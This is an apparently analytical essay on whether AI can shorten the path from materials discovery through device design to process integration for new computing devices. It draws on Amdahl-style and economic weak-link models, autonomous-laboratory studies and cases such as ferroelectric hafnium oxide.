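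Saving labor shortens a schedule when there are too few workers. One du Pont schedule called for 27 mechanics, but only eight were available, and fitting the work to eight lengthened the critical path by about 20 percent. A tool that let eight mechanics do the work of 27 would have removed that delay. AI could help a foundry with too few experienced process engineers in the same way, provided it had enough machine time for the extra experiments.

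Throughput, the number of results per month or year, is a separate quantity again. Wang gives a simple condition for keeping up with a flow of candidates:

*λ* × *q* × *C* / *m* < 1

Here *λ* is the number of candidates that arrive each day, *q* is the share that go on to testing, *C* is the number of days each test takes, and *m* is the number of test stations. If AI proposes ten devices a day, each test takes two days and the laboratory has four stations, *q* has to stay below 0.2, so the laboratory must reject more than eight of every ten candidates before testing or the queue will keep growing. If AI proposed 100 a day, the laboratory would only have to reject more of them, although the ones it kept might be better.

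Gustafson objected to Amdahl's law, arguing that people with faster computers usually take on bigger problems. At Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, he and his colleagues ran three programs on 1,024 processors. The serial share was between 0.4 and 0.8 percent, so Amdahl's formula would allow speedups of roughly 110 to 200. They reported speedups of more than 1,000 for each program. They made the problems larger as they added processors, and measured speedup against the time one processor would have needed for the larger problem.

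Gustafson's measure compares how much work is done in a fixed time, so a gain on it doesn't necessarily mean a device arrives sooner. A laboratory that uses AI to study ten times as many materials in the same three years has increased its throughput tenfold, but discovery still takes three years. The extra work could improve the chance of finding a device that reaches production at all. It shortens the path only if the laboratory stops sooner or finds something that makes a later stage easier.

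### The weakest link in economics

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of research with two steps, summarizing papers and moving fluids into test tubes. If AI does all the summarizing, people still have to move the fluids before anyone can write the next paper. Economists call such tasks complements, meaning more of one is a poor substitute for the other.

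Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, express this with a formula for total output *Y*, which in its simplest form is

*Y* = (*Y*₁^*r* + *Y*₂^*r* + …)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Each *Y*ᵢ is the output of one task, and *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one task can replace another. When *σ* is below 1, *r* is negative and every task is essential. If *σ* is one-half, for example, *r* is −1 and two tasks together give

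*Y* = 1 / (1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂)

*Y* can't exceed *Y*₂, however large *Y*₁ becomes. This is also Amdahl's rule, because if *Y*ᵢ is a task's speed, 1/*Y*ᵢ is the time it takes, and the formula adds up the times.

The economic version can give a larger gain if a firm can move money between tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) considers a laboratory with a fixed budget, a third of which goes to tasks that machines do. With *r* at −1, making the machines infinitely productive multiplies the rate of progress by 2.25. Amdahl's rule would give 1.5, the gain from removing a third of the work. The other factor of 1.5 comes from spending the freed third of the budget on the remaining tasks, which then get 50% more money.

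Jones gives a general formula for the gain when machine productivity rises by a factor of *λ* and machines start with a share *m* of spending:

Gain = (1 − *m* + *m*/*λ*^*b*)^(−1/*b*)

The exponent *b* equals *r*/(*r* − 1) and lies between 0 and 1 when tasks are complements. It is one-half in the example above. As tasks come closer to being needed in fixed proportions, *b* approaches 1 and the formula turns into Amdahl's rule, with shares of spending in place of shares of time.

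Which version fits a new device depends on whether money saved in one stage can shorten another. Savings from circuit design could pay for more test wafers or a second set of tools in process integration. That would shorten process integration if engineers had been waiting for a machine, but not if each experiment depended on the result of the last one. A year saved in circuit design doesn't make a slow wafer experiment any faster, so Amdahl's rule is the safer choice for estimating when one device will arrive. Benjamin Jones's formula is more useful for estimating how much progress a laboratory makes per dollar across many projects.

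He also cites estimates of *r* for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It appeared to be negative in all of them, with a median of about −1. The estimates came from differences between the people on research teams, not between machines. They support the view that research tasks are complements, but are weaker evidence of how AI will affect those tasks.

Extending automation to new tasks may matter more than improving it where it already exists. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American private businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, even with machines improving as they did. The figure is preliminary, and they identified the automated tasks by asking ChatGPT, which they call a heroic measurement. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) likewise expects large gains only once AI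 has taken over most of the weak links. He gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do extremely quickly, although people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

A stricter version of the weak-link idea, that a process is only as fast as its slowest part, is true of throughput when many devices move through the stages at once, but not of the time a single device takes. If a pilot line can integrate one new device every two years, ten discoveries a year will still produce one integrated device every two years. But for a single device on the example path, cutting discovery from three years to 0.3 brings deployment forward by 2.7 years, even though process integration is the slowest stage.

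## Discovery and device design as search followed by proof

To shorten discovery tenfold, AI would have to speed up three kinds of work: proposing a candidate material, making it, and building a simple device that shows the effect researchers want. Proposing a candidate is mostly reading and calculation, which AI does quickly. Making it means finding the right ingredients, temperatures and times, and every attempt occupies a furnace or a deposition chamber. Showing the effect means attaching electrodes, taking measurements and ruling out other causes. If a film's resistance changes after a voltage pulse, for example, the cause could be the film, the electrodes or moisture from the air.

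Device design is similar work with stricter targets. Engineers choose a structure, make a batch of devices, measure them, and change the structure until enough of them meet the targets.

### Why a longer list may not help

Suppose that one candidate in 100 shows a useful effect, and that a laboratory can make and test ten candidates a month. On average it needs 100 tests to find a good one, which takes ten months. If AI lengthens the list from 1,000 candidates to a million and one in 100 is still good, the search still takes ten months. In general,

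Average months to the first success = 1 / (*p* × *r*)

Here *p* is the chance that a tested candidate works and *r* is the number of tests per month. The formula doesn't include the length of the list. AI can shorten the search by raising *p*, which requires better predictions, or by raising *r*, which requires faster experiments. If AI raised *p* to one in 20, the search would take two months.

A longer list can still help if it contains better candidates and the software can pick them out. But after the first success, researchers have to find out why the material works and whether other laboratories get the same result, which takes about as long whether the list had 1,000 candidates or a million.

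### Predicted crystals

The best-known attempt to lengthen the list is GNoME, a set of neural networks from Google DeepMind that predict the energy of a crystal (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, *Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery*, 2023). A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has lower energy. The researchers used the networks to pick out promising crystals, checked them with a slower quantum-mechanical calculation, and added the results to the training data. This produced 2.2 million structures that looked stable against the materials already known. About 381,000 still looked stable when the researchers also compared the new structures with one another.

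GNoME also raised the share of proposals that passed the energy calculation. When its networks had only a chemical formula, about a third passed, compared with about 1 percent in earlier work. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, so the method can find real ones.

However, passing the energy calculation only means that a crystal should be stable at very low temperature. There may be no known way to make it, and it may not be useful in a transistor or a memory cell. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found little evidence among the predictions of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. For a new computing device, *p* is the chance of a useful electrical effect, which GNoME's researchers didn't measure.

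### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, was an attempt to automate the next step. Its robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and took X-ray diffraction patterns, which depend on how the atoms are arranged. Software compared each pattern with the one expected for the target compound and chose another recipe if too little of the target had formed. *An Autonomous Laboratory for the Accelerated Synthesis of Novel Materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

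Other chemists soon disputed that the compounds were new. The predictions assumed ordered crystals, in which each element has its own positions, but two elements can also share a set of positions at random, making the crystal disordered. The powder patterns of ordered and disordered versions can look almost the same. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, argued that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. They concluded that the A-Lab hadn't discovered any new materials. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, replied that it was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and he accepted that a person could analyze the samples better.

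The robots made a large number of powders quickly, but their identification was weak. The 17 days didn't include the more careful analysis that would have established what the powders were. Electronics researchers can't skip that analysis, because the arrangement of atoms strongly affects how a material conducts.

The same problem came up with MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystals to match a requested property. In *A Generative Model for Inorganic Materials Design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) used it to generate materials with a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. Their collaborators made one of the candidates, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and measured 169 gigapascals, fairly close to the target. Generating candidates for a chosen property is also a better way to raise *p* than listing every stable crystal. But Juelsholt (2025) argued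 that the sample was a disordered compound known since 1972, and that MatterGen's training data already contained it.

### What autonomous laboratories have achieved since

Most autonomous laboratories search for the best recipe within a range that people have chosen, rather than for unknown compounds. They usually use Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model from the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. The method balances testing recipes with good predicted results against testing those whose results are most uncertain.

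Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed 42 studies with 63 comparisons between such methods and simpler ones. Their main measure is the acceleration factor:

*AF* = *n*(reference) / *n*(AI)

Each *n* is the number of experiments needed to reach the same result. The median factor was 6. The factor tended to be larger when there were more settings to adjust, which is encouraging for electronic devices, whose recipes have many settings.

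The studies usually used random choice as the comparison. A researcher who picks recipes at random needs about 69 tries for an even chance of hitting the best 1 percent, because 0.99^69 ≈ 1/2. With an acceleration factor of 6, the same result would take about 12 tries. An experienced researcher wouldn't choose at random, so the gain over a person is probably smaller. Adesiji and colleagues call human-directed choice the state of the art without an autonomous laboratory, but few of the studies used it for comparison.

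Most of the comparisons were also retrospective, with the algorithm choosing from a table of experiments that people had already done. In one, a search among 2,121 catalyst compositions needed up to 20 times fewer experiments than random choice. Another, on palladium films, used a model built from real measurements. The algorithm searched for films that conducted well without needing a high annealing temperature, and in 100 simulated steps it matched the result of 10,000 random samples. These tests are a cheap way to compare algorithms, but they leave out broken equipment and bad samples.

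Gains were smaller but still useful in comparisons that used new physical experiments. One team tried 85 process conditions for making perovskites, a family of crystals used in experimental solar cells. Bayesian optimization found four times as many good films as a method that spread its choices evenly. That's impressive for a material that is hard to make consistently, though the team was improving a known kind of film.

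An acceleration factor is a ratio of experiment counts, so the time saved depends on what else the project involves. Suppose an algorithm cuts the search for a good film from 60 experiments to ten, a sixfold acceleration, and each experiment takes a day. If the researchers then spend 90 days building and testing devices with the best film, the total falls from 150 days to 100, a speedup of 1.5. If robots also ran five experiments a day, the search would take two days and the total would be 92, a speedup of 1.63.

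Several 2025 results on electronic materials went beyond choosing better experiments. In *Autonomous Platform for Solution Processing of Electronic Polymers*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) at Argonne National Laboratory used a robotic system called Polybot to process conducting plastics. Polybot adjusted seven settings to find films with high conductivity and few defects. The best recipes gave an average conductivity above 4,500 siemens per centimeter, which is very high for a plastic, and the team showed that these recipes could be scaled up. This was closer to device design than to discovery because Polybot worked on a known material.

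*Flow-Driven Data Intensification to Accelerate Autonomous Inorganic Materials Discovery* (Delgado-Licona et al., 2025) describes a way to reduce the waiting within each experiment. The laboratory, at North Carolina State University, makes quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor crystals, from liquids flowing through a narrow tube. Earlier systems waited for each reaction to settle before measuring it. The new system changes the mixture continuously and measures it as it flows, collecting at least ten times as much data in the same time. The method suits materials that form in a liquid within seconds or minutes. It would help much less with a film that needs hours in a vacuum chamber.

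Measurement can be automated too. Siemenn, Das and colleagues (2025), in *A Self-Supervised Robotic System for Autonomous Contact-Based Spatial Mapping of Semiconductor Properties*, describe a robot at MIT that touches a probe to semiconductor samples and records how well they conduct under light. It made more than 3,000 measurements in 24 hours. A skilled person would need far longer, so robots like this could remove a bottleneck when researchers want to find the sample that conducts best. They help less when researchers don't yet know why a sample behaves as it does, because the researchers must first work out what to measure.

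### Simulation in device design

An engineer who wants to know how a transistor would behave with a thinner channel can make one or simulate it. Running a batch of wafers through a factory takes two to three months, according to *Multimillion Atom Simulations with NEMO 3-D*, a 2009 description of software for simulating very small devices. Simulation can't fully predict the result, but it gives a good first guess, so engineers need fewer batches. It also lets them examine quantities inside the device that instruments can't measure.

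Device simulation software usually divides the device into small regions and solves equations for the electric field and the flow of charge in each. A learned simulator is a neural network trained on the results of many such calculations, and it estimates the answer without solving the equations. If the original calculation takes an hour and the network takes a second, the network is 3,600 times faster per design. But if it needs 2,000 of the slow calculations as training data, studying 100,000 designs takes about 2,028 hours of computing instead of 100,000, which is about 49 times faster.

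That is still a very large gain, and it lets engineers explore structures they would not have had time to simulate. The approach works best for variations on a familiar transistor, because the equations and the material's properties are already known. The gain in calendar time is much smaller, since engineers still have to make and measure the most promising designs.

The equations used to model an unfamiliar device may themselves be wrong. According to NEMO 3-D's developers, ordinary device models treat a material as continuous, which fails when the device is so small that individual atoms matter. Stretching or squeezing such a structure by 2 to 5 percent can change its optical band gap, the energy needed to free an electron with light, by 30 to 100 percent. The developers had to simulate 10 million atoms to match the measured energy levels in one silicon layer grown on silicon-germanium.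 Random variation in the silicon-germanium affected the result, an effect they thought a continuous model probably wouldn't have predicted.

A neural network trained on the continuous model would run faster, but it would leave out the same effect and also give the wrong answer. Training it on atom-by-atom calculations would help, but those calculations also need numbers that researchers fit to known materials. A new device may depend on defects at a surface or on atoms that move when it switches, and until someone has measured them there's little data to train on. After the first measurements, AI can quickly fit a model and suggest which device to make next. This can reduce the number of batches even for an unfamiliar device, but probably not to one.

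### CARISSMA, a test that apparently didn't happen

In October 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offered about $100 million to universities that would use AI and autonomous experiments to develop chip materials with less environmental harm. NIST's *CHIPS AI/AE for Rapid, Industry-informed Sustainable Semiconductor Materials and Processes (CARISSMA) Competition* stated that discovering and deploying a new semiconductor material usually takes "years, even decades," and that measuring a material's properties is often the slowest step in validating it.

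The notice gave more detailed industry estimates for replacing PFAS, a group of long-lasting and potentially harmful chemicals that chip factories use widely. Replacement would take three to four years if a substitute already existed and performed well enough. It would take three to 15 years if the factory had to change its tools or process, and up to 25 years if the industry needed a new chemical or a different way of making the device. These estimates differ widely, partly because of work that happens after discovery.

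CARISSMA aimed to show that new materials and processes could be designed and adopted for industry testing within five years. A material in industry testing isn't yet in production, so comparing five years with the 25-year estimate would exaggerate the speedup. NIST also wanted companies to help set the research targets, which was a sensible way to save time later. For one kind of light-sensitive chemical, the suggested targets included cost and processing temperature as well as performance.

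NIST cited the A-Lab's 41 compounds as evidence that the approach could work, but did not mention the dispute. It also cited a group of linked laboratories that picked 21 promising materials from more than 150,000 candidates in two months, and a company that used AI to reduce the number of candidates it tested by a factor of 100. These are good results for search, but none of them measures how much sooner a factory adopted a material.

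Applicants had to submit short proposals by January 13, 2025. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, last updated that February, still listed an invitation to submit full applications as the next step. The government then changed its plans for chip research. Zhang (2025), in *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*, reported that a single broad call for proposals had become the main way to award the money, with an emphasis on financial returns. According to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), an audit for Congress, the Commerce Department canceled research awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion Congress had provided. CARISSMA probably lapsed before it funded any research, so nobody learned whether its five-year target was realistic.

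The government still funds AI for chip materials. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Definitive Agreement with SandboxAQ for a $500 Million* describes a June 2026 award to the AI company SandboxAQ to look for PFAS substitutes, catalysts, magnets and batteries. These could help chip factories, but none is a new computing device. The announcement promises faster development but gives no figure for the speedup.

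### Ferroelectric hafnium oxide

Hafnium oxide is a useful test case because chip factories already knew how to handle it. Intel had used it as a gate insulator since 2007. Around the same time, researchers at the German memory maker Qimonda were studying thin films of it for memory capacitors and noticed that some behaved strangely. These turned out to be ferroelectric, meaning they have an electric polarization that a voltage can reverse and that remains after the voltage is removed. A device can store a bit in the direction of that polarization.

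Böscke, Müller and colleagues (2011) published the result in *Ferroelectricity in Hafnium Oxide Thin Films*. They added a little silicon to films about 10 nanometers thick and heated them under a covering layer, which kept the atoms from settling into their usual arrangement. The arrangement that formed instead was ferroelectric. Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009, so part of the delay before publication may have been unrelated to the research.

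AI materials prediction might well have missed ferroelectric hafnium oxide. A search for new compounds would have skipped hafnium oxide because it was already known. A search that kept only the most stable crystals would have rejected the ferroelectric form, which isn't the material's most stable one. A search could have included less stable arrangements of known materials, but it would have produced a much longer list, with little to indicate which ones a thin film could stabilize.

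Once researchers knew about the effect, an autonomous laboratory could have helped a great deal. They had to vary the added element, its concentration, the film's thickness and the heating, which are the kinds of settings Bayesian optimization handles well. Over the next few years, several groups found that other added elements worked too, and robots could probably have done the same work in months.

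In 2012, only a year after the first publication, a team that included the chipmaker GlobalFoundries demonstrated a ferroelectric memory transistor based on a 28-nanometer production process. The team could move this quickly because the factory already used hafnium oxide in its gates.

Making the device good enough was much slower. In 2017 GlobalFoundries reported that its ferroelectric transistors could survive about 100,000 write cycles. That could be enough to store a program that rarely changes, but it's far too few for a processor's working memory. Each write can trap charge near the ferroelectric film, and the trapped charge gradually hides the difference between a 0 and a 1. Engineers had to understand this damage and change the layers around the film. In December 2023, 12 years after the discovery was published, the memory maker Micron presented a 32-gigabit chip that used ferroelectric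 capacitors instead and was nearly as fast as ordinary working memory, but it was still a conference result.

Some of those 12 years went to process integration, and some may have passed because buyers were content with existing memory. But even with a familiar material, engineers needed a long time to learn how the device wears out and how to prevent it. AI could have suggested better layers and analyzed the failures sooner, but the engineers would still have had to make each new version and write data to it until it failed.

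### Speedups for the two stages

The table below splits the example path's three years of discovery and two years of device design into parts and gives a cautious and an optimistic new duration for each. The split and the speedups are judgments because nobody has measured them for a complete device project.

| Part of the work | Old duration (months) | With low speedup | With high speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
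| Proposing candidates | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Making them | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Showing and reproducing the effect | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| **Discovery** | **36** | **24** | **9** |
| Simulation and analysis | 6 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Making and measuring devices | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| **Device design** | **24** | **20** | **9.6** |

In the low case for discovery, AI proposes candidates four times faster and somewhat shortens the search for recipes, but proof takes as long as before. In the high case, the material suits an autonomous laboratory, which finds good recipes four times faster, and robots do much of the measuring. Proof still takes five months because other laboratories have to make their own samples and people have to rule out other explanations. A tenfold speedup would leave less than four months for all three parts, which seems unlikely unless the effect is easy to measure and the material is easy to make.

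The device design figures assume six rounds of devices at three months each. In the low case, AI speeds up the computer work, but engineers still need all six rounds. In the high case, better simulations and better-chosen experiments cut the number to three. This twofold reduction is smaller than the median acceleration factor of 6 because engineers also have to learn how an unfamiliar device fails, and the published factors mostly measure progress toward a known target.

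The resulting judgment is a stage speedup of 1.5 to 4 for discovery and 1.2 to 2.5 for device design.

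## Process integration as a series of wafer experiments

A device usually passes its first tests under favorable conditions. Engineers choose temperatures that suit it, leave out steps that might harm it, and measure it soon after making it. In process integration, the device has to survive all the other steps of making a chip without damaging anything else on the wafer.

### Why a working device can fail in a full process

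Heat limits where engineers can put a new film. Above the wiring, the heat needed to form the film may damage the metal. Below the wiring, heat from later steps may change the film's crystal structure. Intel solved a similar problem with its dummy gate, which added steps to the process.

Atoms of an unfamiliar metal can also stay behind in a machine and contaminate wafers for other products, where even small amounts may change how the transistors switch. Foundries therefore keep new materials away from their production tools. Gottscho and colleagues add that even a 300-millimeter line built for prototypes can end up with restrictions like a factory's, because many of its machines support only one standard process and the operators worry that an unusual experiment will disable a machine.

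A small laboratory sample may not show the variation across a full wafer. Suppose a film is 10 nanometers thick at the center of a wafer and 9 nanometers at the edge. On a sample two centimeters wide, the film could look even. If a device's switching voltage is proportional to the film's thickness, devices at the edge will switch at a voltage 10 percent lower than those at the center, and a circuit designed for one voltage might fail at the other.

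Later steps can also damage a device that survived the earlier ones. One of the last is dicing, which cuts the finished wafer into separate chips. *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Leeftink, Doll and colleagues, 2025) describes how a cutting laser melts material that then hardens on the chip's edge. The heat can weaken the chip, and cracks can spread into its circuits. To limit this damage, the machine first cuts shallow trenches, then makes the main cut, and repairs the edge in a final pass. An expert often needs two to four weeks to find good settings for a new kind of wafer.

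Fixing one of these problems can easily cause another. A lower temperature might protect the wiring but leave more defects in the film. Engineers can predict some of these effects, but they have to make test wafers to find the rest.

### The learning-cycle formula

A learning cycle is one round of making test wafers, measuring them and choosing the next experiment. If each cycle starts when the previous one ends, the stage takes

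*T* = *n*(*c* + *d*)

Here *n* is the number of cycles, *c* is the factory time for each, and *d* is the time to analyze the results and decide what to try next. The example path's four years of process integration, or 208 weeks, could consist of 16 cycles, each with ten weeks in the factory and three weeks of analysis and planning. These numbers were chosen to fit the example, and a real project would mix longer and shorter cycles.

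| Change | Cycles (*n*) | Factory weeks (*c*) | Analysis weeks (*d*) | Total weeks | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 10 | 3 | 208 | 1 |
| Analysis takes half a week | 16 | 10 | 0.5 | 168 | 1.24 |
| Half as many cycles | 8 | 10 | 3 | 104 | 2 |
| Both | 8 | 10 | 0.5 | 84 | 2.48 |

Even instant analysis would only cut the total to 160 weeks, a speedup of 1.3. Halving the number of cycles would help much more, because each avoided cycle also saves ten weeks in the factory. AI could therefore help most by choosing better experiments, even if it took as long as a person to choose them.

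The formula leaves out some ways of learning faster. Engineers can start a second batch before the first one comes back, although they have to choose its recipes without the first batch's results. They can also divide a batch of 24 wafers to test six recipes on four wafers each. This can reduce *n* if the recipes are well chosen and the engineers can tell which differences matter.

### Time in the factory

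NEMO 3-D's developers wrote in 2009 that a batch of wafers takes two to three months, and Wong and colleagues gave a figure of three to four months in 2026. This suggests that newer processes take longer, though neither figure came from a survey of factories. The ten weeks used in the example is therefore short for a full run on an advanced process. If *c* were 15 weeks, the same 16 cycles would take 288 weeks, and cutting analysis to half a week would speed them up by a factor of only 1.16.

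Wafers spend part of that time waiting. They return to the same kinds of machine again and again, and they have to queue whenever a machine is busy or broken. When a factory runs steadily, a simple rule called Little's law gives the average time:

*c* = wafers in progress / wafers finished per week

A factory with 60,000 wafers in progress that finishes 6,000 a week takes an average of ten weeks to process a wafer. If better scheduling raised output by 5 percent with the same number in progress, the average would fall to about 9.5 weeks. If the number in progress also rose by 5 percent, the average would stay at ten weeks.

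AI can do some of this scheduling. In *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication*, Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues (2026) trained software to decide which batch a machine should take next, using reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score for each result. The team, which included a researcher from the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, tested the software in detailed simulations of real operating conditions, where it consistently raised both throughput and the share of time that machines were in use. That would be valuable to a factory owner, but it may not help an engineer who is waiting for test wafers, because busier machines often have longer queues.

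Factories already reduce waiting more directly by letting urgent batches go to the front of each queue. Suppose a batch spends four of its ten weeks in processing and six waiting. Priority that removed five of the waiting weeks would cut *c* to five weeks and the whole stage to 128 weeks, a speedup of 1.63. Priority can't shorten the processing, and it delays other batches, so none would benefit if every batch had it.

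Engineers can also run a wafer through only part of the process. To test whether a film survives heating, they may only need to deposit, heat and measure it, without building the transistors and all the wiring. If eight of the 16 cycles used such wafers and took three weeks in the factory instead of ten, the stage would shorten from 208 weeks to 152, a speedup of 1.37. The other eight cycles would still need the full process, because engineers can't detect a conflict with a step the wafer skipped.

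A dedicated research line does not compete with production, but its machines must also suit research. Gottscho and colleagues point out that standard 300-millimeter tools work within a narrow range of conditions because their designers wanted high output and even results. They propose custom research tools, or production tools that can run a wider range of experiments and then return reliably to their normal settings. Smaller wafers would let researchers try more materials without putting a large factory at risk.

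If wafers were processed faster, measurement would take up a larger share of each cycle. To see inside a new device, engineers often cut a thin slice and image it with a transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through the slice. Gottscho and colleagues call the resulting data the most accurate available, but expensive and laborious to collect. AI could analyze the images in minutes, but preparing the samples might still take days. The group's proposal therefore includes faster measurements that don't destroy the wafer, as well as digital twins, which are computer models that engineers update with data from the real machines.

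### Engineers against algorithms

Many process steps need careful tuning before engineers can combine them. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) compared people with algorithms at tuning one such step. The researchers, including Gottscho, all worked at Lam Research, a maker of chipmaking equipment.

They turned the task into a game about plasma etching, in which an electrically charged gas removes material from a wafer. The player had to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide by choosing a recipe of settings such as pressure, power and gas flow. A simulator returned six measurements and a picture of the hole. Each recipe cost the player $1,000, plus $1,000 for each batch of recipes, roughly as in a real laboratory. The aim was to meet every target at the lowest total cost. A random recipe had about a 1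 in 33,000 chance of meeting them all.

The game used a simulator instead of real wafers. Real wafers would have been expensive, and small differences between wafers, machines and measurements would have made it hard to compare players. The simulator gave everyone the same conditions, but it also removed some of the problems that make process development difficult.

Six process engineers took part, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the juniors to make the same progress. Everyone improved quickly at first and then struggled to meet all six targets at once. The best engineer finished for $105,000.

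The algorithms were three versions of Bayesian optimization with no prior knowledge of etching. Each made 100 attempts, starting from 32 random recipes. Only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer. The researchers let one of the other attempts continue past the engineer's total cost, and it met the targets at a cost of $739,000.

In the winning method, the best engineer chose the early experiments and narrowed the range of settings, and then an algorithm took over. With the best algorithm and handover time, the median cost was $52,000, about half of what the engineer had spent alone. Handing over too early usually cost more than leaving the engineer to finish. Handing over too late also wasted money, because the engineer's last experiments were expensive and added little useful information.

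The engineer raised a random recipe's chance of success 90-fold, from 0.003 percent to 0.27 percent, by narrowing the settings. The result is therefore less encouraging for an unfamiliar device, where even an expert may not know which settings to rule out. A newer AI system that had learned from many earlier processes might supply some of this knowledge, but the algorithms in the game started with none.

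Halving the cost would save less than half the time. The engineers tried an average of four recipes per batch, which cost $5,000, so the best engineer's $105,000 would have paid for about 21 batches. The algorithms tried one recipe per batch, at $2,000. If the engineer handed over to an algorithm after spending $30,000 on six batches, the remaining $22,000 would pay for 11 more. The total would fall from 21 batches to 17, a speedup of about 1.24. A handover at $20,000 would bring the total to 20 batches and save almost no time.

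These handover figures are only illustrations, but they show why batch size matters. Kanarik and colleagues wanted to spend as little as possible, so testing one recipe at a time made sense. A company in a hurry might prefer an algorithm that proposes ten recipes at once, even if it wastes several of them.

### Tests since 2023

*Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain on plasma etching. Its method uses one neural network to predict what the etching machine will produce from a recipe, and another to propose a recipe for a desired result. The second network is trained using the first network's predictions, and its recipes are then corrected using the real machine's output. The method reached its targets in five iterations and did better than Bayesian optimization and human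 experts.

Five iterations would be very few for a real etching process, but that count excludes the earlier data needed to train the imitation. The correction step also depends on how the machine's output would change with a small change in each setting. A simulator can provide this directly, but engineers with a real machine would have to estimate it, perhaps by processing more wafers. The result is therefore a good reason to test the method in a factory, but weak evidence of how many learning cycles a factory would save.

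The laser-dicing experiments are better evidence because Leeftink and colleagues used an industrial machine and real wafers. Their software adjusted 11 settings while balancing six goals, including cutting speed and chip strength. Strength tests break the chips, so the software used quick optical inspections to find promising settings before moving on to the slower tests. On wafers with finished circuits, it found a process that was 34 percent faster than the expert's and left the chips just as strong.

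The 34 percent refers to how fast the machine cuts wafers once the recipe is found, so it doesn't measure how much sooner the software found it. The other clear benefit was that a technician could run the experiments without an expert choosing each one. An expert then improved the cutting speed further. This agrees with Kanarik's finding that people and algorithms work well together, although here the expert worked after the software.

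AI can also do some process work without wafers. Light passing through a mask doesn't reproduce very small shapes exactly, so engineers distort the mask to make the printed pattern come out right. They write a recipe that tells correction software how to do this. *VPEvolve* (2026) describes a language-model agent that edits these recipes, runs a commercial correction tool and studies the remaining errors. With ten tool runs per case, the agent had a lower maximum error than seven other methods on both chip layers tested.

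That could save engineers a lot of time between wafer runs, which would reduce *d*. It might also reduce *n* if the corrected masks print well the first time. But the benchmark measured errors in software, using a design kit for research on 45-nanometer chips. It didn't test whether the agent could correct an advanced process from measurements of printed wafers.

Each of these experiments improved one step, usually with the targets already known, and none integrated a new device. An integration engineer may first have to work out why a chip fails and which of hundreds of steps is responsible. AI could help by searching old results for similar failures, although a new device will have few results to search.

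### The EPIC Center

On October 12, 2026, Applied Materials, a large maker of chipmaking equipment, unveiled the EPIC Center, a research facility in Sunnyvale, California. Its partners include TSMC, Intel, Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix, according to *The AI boom is sending Silicon Valley back to the future* (Oreskovic, 2026). The company says the center will cut the time from "concept to commercialization" from 10 to 12 years to as little as six, a speedup of 1.7 to 2 times. Total investment should reach $5 billion.

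Most of the expected saving comes from reorganizing the work. According to Applied Materials' *Accelerating AI innovation at the EPIC Center*, chip research has usually been done in sequence, with materials research, equipment development and pilot production in different places. At EPIC, chipmakers' engineers will work alongside Applied's on technology three to four generations ahead of production. The chipmakers can begin developing a process before the equipment is ready for sale and tell the equipment designers what needs to change.

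A chipmaker that waits for a finished machine may discover only then that the machine can't make the film it needs. If the chipmaker and toolmaker start together, they could plausibly save time by avoiding that delay and reducing the number of learning cycles. Applied Materials (2023) said that chipmakers would get access to new tools months or even years before they could install similar ones in their own facilities.

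Applied also has a strong commercial interest in the claim. It sells the equipment, and a chipmaker that develops a process on Applied's newest machines will probably buy those machines for production. In 2023 the company promised only to save "several years" and warned that its plans might not work out. The more precise target of six years hasn't been tested, since the center has only just opened. On that schedule, a project starting there now would reach the market around 2032.

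The target covers the whole path from concept to commercialization, including device design and at least some of the production ramp, so a twofold speedup overall doesn't imply a twofold speedup in process integration. Not all of the time saved would come from AI, because earlier access to equipment would help even if engineers did all the analysis themselves.

AI and a faster research line could still each increase the speedup from the other. If a facility like EPIC cuts *c* from ten weeks to six, a stage with 16 cycles and three weeks of analysis per cycle takes 144 weeks instead of 208. If AI then halves the number of cycles and cuts analysis to half a week per cycle, the stage takes 52 weeks, a further speedup of 2.77. With the slower line, the same AI gave a speedup of 2.48, because analysis took up a smaller share of each cycle.

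### The speedup for process integration

In the low case, AI halves analysis from three weeks to 1.5 and eliminates only one of the 16 cycles. Factory time stays at ten weeks. The stage takes 172.5 weeks, a speedup of 1.2. This case would fit a device with unfamiliar materials, where engineers keep finding new kinds of failure and have little earlier data to draw on.

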